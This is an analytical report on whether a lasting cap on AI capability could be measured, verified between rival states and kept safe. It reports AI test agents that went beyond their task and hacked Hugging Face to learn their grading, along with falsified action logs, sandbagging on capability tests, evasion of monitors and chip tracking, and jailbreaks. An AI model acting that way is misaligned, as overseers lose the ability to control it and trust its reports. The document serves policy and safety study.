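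Halving the speed of progress would be a large achievement for a transitional regime but a serious defect in a permanent ceiling. GPT-4o and o3 are about 18 points apart on Epoch AI's index, and at 6.9 points a year, developers could make another gain of that size in under three years without lowering loss. Ivanov doubts that his result applies neatly to the leading companies. If a limit left reinforcement learning as the only way forward, they would put more money into it, and progress at a fixed loss might be faster than he measured.

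### Tests of what a model can do

A regulator could instead test directly for the abilities it fears, as companies already do under their safety frameworks. This would catch a dangerous model however its developer trained it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, warned that such rules depend on accurate tests, and that testing was not on track to fill the role people expected it to.

Many tests stop being informative within a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. A saturated test like this can still show that a model has crossed a line at, say, 80%, but not how far past it the model has gone, which is a problem for any plan to raise limits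 in stages.

METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. It has no fixed maximum, but it makes a poor legal threshold. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

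The exact time horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the rate of doubling hardly changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters little for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it would matter for enforcing a limit. If the limit were 100 hours, a regulator could not tell whether a model that scored exactly 100 had a true horizon of 43 hours or 230, and a company facing a ban would go to court over it.

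Good scores can also overstate what a model can do in practice. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular programming test.

Tests that understate a model's ability are more dangerous for a limit than tests that overstate it. A company that advertises its model's high scores on public coding benchmarks would struggle to tell a regulator that the model can barely code. But it has no such commercial reason to want high scores on tests for help with biological weapons, where a low score suits everyone involved. A model might also underperform deliberately, without the company's involvement, if it recognised the test and had some reason to avoid restrictions. METR's researchers compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability in November and found that recent models are increasingly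 able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a test environment looks fake. Models therefore have more of the information they would need to fail capability tests deliberately, though the finding doesn't show that they do so. Evaluators can train a model briefly on the tested task to bring out hidden ability, but this adds work and may not succeed with a model that is good at concealment.

Testing also becomes more expensive as models improve. Suppose an evaluator wants 50 tasks, with three successful human attempts at each to establish how long it takes. This requires 150 hours of skilled work if each task takes an hour, but 15,000 hours if each takes 100. The larger figure is between seven and eight years of one person's full-time labour, and at $100 an hour it would cost $1.5 million before anyone had tested a model. A frontier developer could pay that easily, but an underfunded agency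 might not, and the agency would have to prepare the tasks long before a 60-day waiting period began. The full title of METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Using several measures together

Kaplan's answer is to track pretraining loss along with a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators embedded in the companies would provide outside checks. He would use these measures alongside Amodei's waiting period.

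Using both loss and capability tests fills some obvious gaps. If a company switched from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its loss would stay steady but its capability score would rise. Loss also has an advantage over the tests, because evaluators can calculate it before reinforcement learning has taught the model to pursue goals, when the model is much less likely to be hiding anything.

A regulator would still have to decide how to combine the measures. Suppose each of the four has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model and a 5% chance of flagging a safe one, and that their errors are independent. If crossing any one threshold is enough to stop a model, the chance of missing a dangerous one falls to 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But the chance of stopping a safe model rises to 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, and companies would lobby hard against a rule that blocked so many harmless products.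 They would prefer a rule that stops a model only if it crosses all four thresholds, but that would miss about three quarters of the dangerous models. In practice the errors would overlap, since a model that can deceive monitors can probably also hide its abilities in tests, so even a rule that stops models at any one threshold would miss more than 0.8% of the dangerous ones.

Kaplan fears recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and the measure closest to that is the hardest to determine. Even with Anthropic's unredacted report, METR could not settle whether July's models had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Several imperfect measures are better than one, but someone with authority would have to make a judgement when the measures conflicted.

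### How long a limit on the leaders matters

Even a perfectly measured capability limit protects people only from the developers it binds. Epoch AI's published release dates and scores give a rough idea of how far behind Chinese developers are.

| Chinese model | Released in 2026 | Score | First US model to score higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8½ months |
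| Qwen3.7-Max | May | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August | 156.4 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 5 months |

These lags are approximate. Kimi K3's could be anywhere from three to seven months, given the uncertainty in its score alone. The comparison also covers only released models. OpenAI's loss data include a stronger model that the company was keeping internal, so the lag behind the best American systems is longer. Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months may allow for this.

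DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open-weight model, so its lag of eight and a half months suggests how soon anyone can download abilities that only a leading company once had. It is unclear whether open-weight models are falling further behind. Ivanov's figure for the best of them is 13.3 points a year, well below the 16.6 points he cites for the whole frontier. But Epoch AI's own page gives 14 points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared, and by that figure the two rates would hardly differ.

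If the leading US developers stopped at today's level and nobody else did, others would catch up in four to nine months, assuming the current lag held. The limit would then have delayed dangerous abilities by less than one year of a 20-year regime. Even if catching up took four times as long without a leader to copy, the delay would be three years at most.

Open-weight releases make this worse. Once someone publishes a model just below the limit, others can train it further with reinforcement learning, which raises its capability without changing the original model's loss. Measurements of pretraining alone would not capture that increase.

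As training gets cheaper, people who were never in the race join it. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ in ten years. That is about a sixth of what even the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, and sixteen H100s could do it in little more than a day. A strict regime would probably slow these gains, but it would have to slow them enormously for a limit on a handful of companies to matter much after several decades.

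A lag of some months is still useful for other purposes. If a new model can find holes in hospital software, its developer can help hospitals fix them before attackers get an equally capable model. A transitional regime can use the lag this way with each new generation of models, but a regime meant to last for decades can use it only once, to bring in the developers who are catching up. The most important of those developers are in a country whose government will want proof that the Americans have stopped too.

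## Whether rival states can verify and keep an agreement

The United States and China would want the same proof of compliance from each other. No inspection system catches every violation, but one is sufficient if it makes cheating not worth the risk.

### How likely detection has to be

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes the condition from a textbook on arms-control inspection. If P is the chance that a cheat gets caught, cheating does not pay when

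P × penalty > (1 − P) × gain

which is the same as

P > gain / (gain + penalty)

Suppose, for illustration, that a country would gain 10 from a secret AI project if undetected and lose 40 if caught. The chance of detection must then be more than 20% to deter the project. In the table, the loss stays at 40 while the gain rises. The last column is for a project that takes two years, with an independent chance of discovery in each.

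| Gain from cheating | Detection needed overall | Detection needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 11% |
| 100 | 71% | 47% |
| 1,000 (decisive superiority) | 96% | 80% |

If the gain from cheating were 1,000, the penalty would have to rise to 4,000 for a 20% chance of detection to deter it again. Sanctions are unlikely to do a superpower that much harm. As in the repeated game, threats stop working once the cheating state has won, so detection helps only if it comes early enough to stop the work.

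The gain is much smaller for a government that fears losing control of its own AI, which is the risk Roussel and colleagues modelled. Modest inspections might then be enough.

### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest thing to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC and ASML have near-monopolies and that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. They think the kind of chip tracking in the MIRI draft is technically sufficient today, though they don't examine the legal and commercial obstacles. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei within a year of tighter US controls, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*.

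Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch could trace to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, running at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁷ operations, Aguirre's proposed cap, in about a month.

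Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s has chillers like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if a government actively hid a site, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

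Electricity records could reveal smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much power as 20 American homes use. Few ordinary businesses use power so steadily. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites. The utility compared the electricity entering each part of the grid with what its meters recorded, and cut the theft by over 80%.

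A careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or office that already uses a lot of power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites could hide a 16-chip cluster this way. Distributed training would let many clusters work on one model, but every extra site is another chance to be caught. If inspectors visit a random share *s* of the candidate sites, and the cheat uses *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is

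1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ

The table gives the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of discovery within two years. The last row extends Parshall's arithmetic to the MIRI draft's limit.

| Size of secret training run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Inspections needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | About 91,000 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. A strict limit is therefore much harder to police than a loose one, and regulators will have to adopt strict limits as algorithms improve.

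Parshall's method also assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. That is reasonable when the US government is looking for a private company on its own territory, but not when the cheat is a government that controls the grid, can falsify its records and can build its own power stations. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise leave out how the United States and China would check each other. The numbers are good evidence that a willing government could police its own citizens, but much weaker evidence that it could catch a rival.

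### Checking what declared chips do

Inspectors who have found a data centre must still tell permitted work from forbidden work. Under a cap on training, for example, a company could use its chips to answer customers' questions but not to train a large new model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could begin these with little preparation, but nobody knows how reliably they would catch a small, loyal team. The three technical methods use features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

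Some of that progress has come since. Chips that train a model together tend to work in step, which gives their power use a recognisable rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that an external meter can detect training even when the operator has declared only ordinary use. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested a related method on an Nvidia H200, with periods of training hidden among declared work.

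| Method | What it could reveal | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly monitored fences, gates and cameras | Chips entering or leaving a site | Feasible within two years |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Anything a source knows | Usable now; reliability unknown |
| Power sensors | Training disguised as ordinary use | Early tests succeed; secure equipment still needed |
| Devices on network cables | Data passing between chips | Design stage |
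| Features built into chips | A record of the programs run | Needs research |

The first rating comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), which notes that the START nuclear treaty had similar monitoring at factory gates. For network cables, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design. For the last row, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that the security features in current AI chips did not yet work across many chips at once. Frontier training uses thousands of chips.

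Reinforcement learning may be harder to identify with power tests, because a model in this stage of training spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for customers. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's result covers only training in which the chips work in step.

Each side would also have to trust the verification equipment. China is unlikely to rely on security features in American-designed chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. Embedded evaluators, which Amodei calls the key to verifying any slowdown, avoid some of these technical problems. But they can only monitor projects they know about, and neither government is likely to admit foreigners to a secret military laboratory.

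### What chip smuggling reveals

US export controls are an early test of whether officials can keep track of chips. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He was referring to smuggling into China and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged the smuggling before.

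Senators asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. He added that Nvidia had deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That may well be true, but the claim also suits Nvidia, which earns money on each sale and faces questions about its customers.

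The scale of chip smuggling into China is uncertain. McGuire (2026) recounts in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators pressed Huang on how many chips had reached the country. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. At 40% of their rated speed, 140,000 H100s working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in three weeks.

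Chip smuggling is weaker evidence against a treaty than it first appears, because export controls are one-sided and China has no reason to help enforce them. Under a treaty that both governments wanted, customs officers and police in both countries would work to stop smuggling. But the chips already smuggled into China would still be there. Chinese officials would have to declare chips that their companies had obtained illegally, and American officials would have no sales records to check the total against.

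### How four earlier agreements fared

Governments have tried to restrain dangerous or valuable technologies before, with very different amounts of checking.

| Agreement | What was checked | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | Nothing, routinely | The Soviet Union violated it from the start |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | Nuclear material in states without the bomb | 56 years so far, with a few serious breaches |
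| Washington Naval Treaty, signed 1922 | Large warships, mostly by outside observation | About 14 years |
| Montreal Protocol, in force 1989 | Reported production and trade; scientists also sample the air | 37 years so far |

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government expanded its secret biological weapons programme around when the convention took effect, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Whistleblowers can evidently expose even a closed state, but Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention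 took effect, and a secret AI project might need only two years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done much better. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections helped, as did the difficulty of making bomb material and American and Soviet pressure on allies. Iraq still ran a secret programme before 1991, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and inspectors gained wider powers after its discovery. In 1992 they found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium declaration, but the penalty for being caught was too small to stop the country from announcing its withdrawal in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

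The treaty is also a poor model for a deal between superpowers, because it lets the five strongest nuclear states of the 1960s keep their weapons, while a limit on AI would have to restrain the states that lead in AI.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship fleets of the leading naval powers. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy accepted the caps mainly because a building race would have been ruinously expensive. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so rivals could count them without inspectors. The navies competed in cruisers instead, since the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and Japan and Italy built some that were over the size limit. The treaty ended because a more militarist Japanese government no longer accepted a smaller fleet, an objection that better verification would not have resolved. Japan gave notice in 1934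 and left two years later.

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has the best record of the four. Substitutes were affordable, richer countries helped poorer ones pay for them, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Scientists can also detect cheating without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. Factories had been using CFC-11 to save a little money on insulating foam, so neither China nor anyone else had much reason to defend them.

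Limits on the largest data centres would resemble past treaty limits on battleships. Inspectors could count the data centres fairly well, but developers would move to whatever the treaty had failed to limit, and a new government might withdraw. Small hidden projects would be more like biological weapons, which are hard to detect. AI has no equivalent of the air sampling that detects CFC-11 emissions. Specialised AI tools are a substitute for superintelligence only for a government that doesn't want superiority over its rivals.

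### Where diplomacy stands

As a first step, the United States and China agreed during President Xi's visit to Washington in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold talks on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Officials had already discussed sharing early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

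A hotline sets no limits on AI and gives neither side a way to check the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments using different names for the subject, "Super Intelligence" in the American text and AI in the Chinese one. China also has a record of not answering crisis calls. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. On the other hand, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that crisis channels can last without trust, because each side benefits from avoiding a misunderstanding. This is a good reason to expect the US-China hotline to survive, but it is not a good reason to expect limits on AI to follow.

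The UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI on 23 September. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). A year earlier he had told the Council that the United States "totally" rejected centralised international control of AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls (Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). On 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, and for independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The Council's obvious weakness is that the United States,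 China and Russia can each veto any binding measure, just as the Soviet Union could have blocked a finding about its biological weapons.

Britain is trying a smaller forum. It takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies next year, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

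- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.

- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.

- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third could eventually support verification, and Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami. But none of the four restricts what anyone may build, and G20 declarations are not legally binding. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs both the United States and China. Enikos's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, describes American reservations, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

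A serious accident might change this. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, and Baker and colleagues cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis. This year's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, have so far led to a hotline and a draft list of principles. If a larger shock persuaded both governments to accept limits, they would need verification equipment quickly, and much of it doesn't exist yet. Researchers could build and test it without waiting for a treaty.

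## Whether AI below the limit stays safe

Even with perfect verification, a limit controls only the AI above it. The systems it permits could still cause a disaster, or do the research that lets someone build AI above the limit.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with fewer safeguards than its products have. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model, comparable in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company never planned to release.

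Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared, unauthorised message board in under a week. One agent handed out assignments to hundreds of others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test would grade them.

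Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but went ahead anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The attack gained the agents nothing. They had already worked out the flags but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them, which OpenAI's version did not do.

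The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related fault in early July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI then quarantined the model, delayed some training, isolated its test systems more strictly and used more computing power to monitor agents' reasoning. The longer pauses came later. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have similar abilities soon.

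The outside investigation was independent but narrow. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. Those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI paid no fee, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of model use and could redact non-public information. The investigators did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI or the company's handling of the warning signs, so the public account of both comes largely from OpenAI.

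The incident did little damage, but it is a problem for anyone who would rely on a ban on superintelligence, because such a ban would have permitted every model involved. A rule requiring approval before release would not have covered the main model either, because OpenAI was using it only internally.

### Attacks on simulated networks

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models took over a hardened, simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network's designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part in July's incident than the unreleased research model, never succeeded.

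The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. So the result doesn't show that anyone with $168 can take over a well-run company. But missing safeguards are realistic in some important cases, such as when a criminal has stolen a model's weights or a developer is testing an agent internally.

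Other results also show rapid improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither solved any in the "Elite" category. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks a model can complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, or increasing nearly sixfold each year.

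AISI thinks models increasingly become better hackers as a by-product of becoming better at programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This would make it hard for a regulator to hold back hacking ability while letting other abilities improve, and a limit that permits AI to do a software engineer's job will probably also permit AI that is a capable attacker.

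More capable models have not reliably behaved better. In September, a month after OpenAI described its new safeguards, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI also reported an incident of its own, in which an agent did something unsanctioned during a routine hacking test.

### Evidence that defences work

Safeguards against misuse have improved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart by testing how long it took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. They still managed to break every system they tested.

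AI also helps defenders find and repair flaws. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 86% of the flaws that organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 68%. The average cost was about $152 per task. This year's repairs to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own systems, described earlier, were on a much larger scale.

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code before publishing it, and one fix can protect every user and force attackers to find another flaw. These advantages depend on users installing the fix. If a hospital takes six months to update its software, attackers have that long to exploit a flaw that the update made public.

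Governments are starting to test AI defence outside the laboratory. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from Britain's technology department and its cyber security centre, describes work on using frontier models to protect public bodies and warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding. That warning applies both to the encouraging results from DARPA's contest, where no attacker was racing to exploit the planted flaws, and to the alarming ones from AISI's simulated network, which nobody was defending.

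### How much AI speeds up AI research

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on self-improvement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

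METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The company's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on it and then began gaining about 29, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

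The estimate depends on which models METR counts. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic may have been catching up after a weak start, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. Or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. An earlier speed-up had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress became almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies began to build reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning.

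The public can check very little of this because of Anthropic's redactions to METR's report. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less confident, calling it "plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor overall. An outside evaluator was therefore useful even though it couldn't publish most of what it saw.

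Anthropic has published some figures of its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, summarises the results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Research and engineering that Claude led | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August |
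| Work that Claude did with no human involvement | None |
| Agents working at once on the main internal platform | About 30,000 |
| Actions that a live monitor blocked | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts that a second monitor flagged | About 100,000 a week |
| Flagged transcripts that reached a human reviewer | About 50 a week |
| Research computing spent on safety | 6% in one week of July |

"Led" means Claude took a broad request and did most of the task, and a person approved the result. Although the ratings behind these shares were themselves Claude-based, they matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two employees rating the same task.

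Anthropic's agents produce an estimated 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The second monitor flags one or two in every thousand, and human reviewers see only about one in every one to two million, plus the actions that the live monitor blocks. Oversight therefore depends almost entirely on whether the automated monitors flag the right ones.

Anthropic's figure for the safety share is probably too low, because the company counted work that served both safety and capabilities as capabilities work. The figure also covers only one week, so it can't show a trend. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and capabilities, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached any conclusions.

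### Why a stopping point could be hard to hold

A limit just below superintelligence would leave many people with AI that is very good at AI research, and anyone who decided to cross the limit could use it to do so. Suppose the limit sits two years of ordinary progress below the level at which AI could escape human control. At twice the ordinary pace, a secret project would cover the distance in one year, and at five times the pace, in less than five months. If inspectors had a 95% chance of finding a two-year project, and were as likely to find a still-hidden project in one month as in any other, their chance would fall to 78% for the one-year project and about 45% for the shortest.

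Much depends on whether faster research speeds up further research. The table shows how long AI's efficiency would take to double ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold, if the first doubling took six months.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 2.2 years |
| The same time | 5 years |
| 25% more time than the last | 16.6 years |

METR's data fit either a single jump to a faster pace or the start of a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, whose November update Globaia summarises, expect 2027 to deliver roughly two years of progress at the old rate if the faster pace holds, and four to five years if the loop has started. All six forecasters expect an AI that can match the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

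There are reasons to expect brakes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' output. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

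rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

so tripling the rate with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates that AI may already be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, which is close to the twelvefold gain that staff informally report.

By the same formula, if AI multiplied research labour by ten, regulators could cancel the gain by cutting the computing power available for experiments to a tenth. This supports Lifland and his colleagues' preference for capping research compute, which is also fairly easy to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic's September post called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But if AI later multiplied labour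 by a hundred, the cap would have to fall to a hundredth of the original level, and companies would fight each cut.

People may be another bottleneck. AI already leads much of the coding at frontier companies, but people still choose what to work on and what to release. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. But METR also saw no clear shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress from accelerating further in the next twelve months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

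Experts also underestimated the speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, had expected a gain of only 15% to 30% this year. In August, even the most bullish forecaster at the AI Futures Project gave a pace this fast less than a 4% chance. A regulator choosing a safe distance below superintelligence would have had to rely on forecasts like these.

### Small risks over many years

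A rare failure becomes likely when there are enough chances for it to happen. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to recruit others to cheat, and a company ran 30,000 agents independently, the chance that at least one would try would be about 95%. Such a failure happened at OpenAI in July, even though only a small minority of its agents joined the message board.

The number of people with access to powerful AI matters in the same way. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is proportional to the number of capable users times the average risk from each. If the number of users grows fourfold a year, which is as fast as Genewein and colleagues assume computing costs will fall, the risk per user has to fall by three quarters every year to keep the total steady. If the number grows by 20% a year, the risk per user has to fall by only 17%.

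The next table starts with a 1% chance of catastrophe in the first year.

| Yearly change in the risk | Catastrophe within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 8% | 9.5% |
| Stays the same | 18% | 39% |
| Rises by 10% | 44% | Almost certain |

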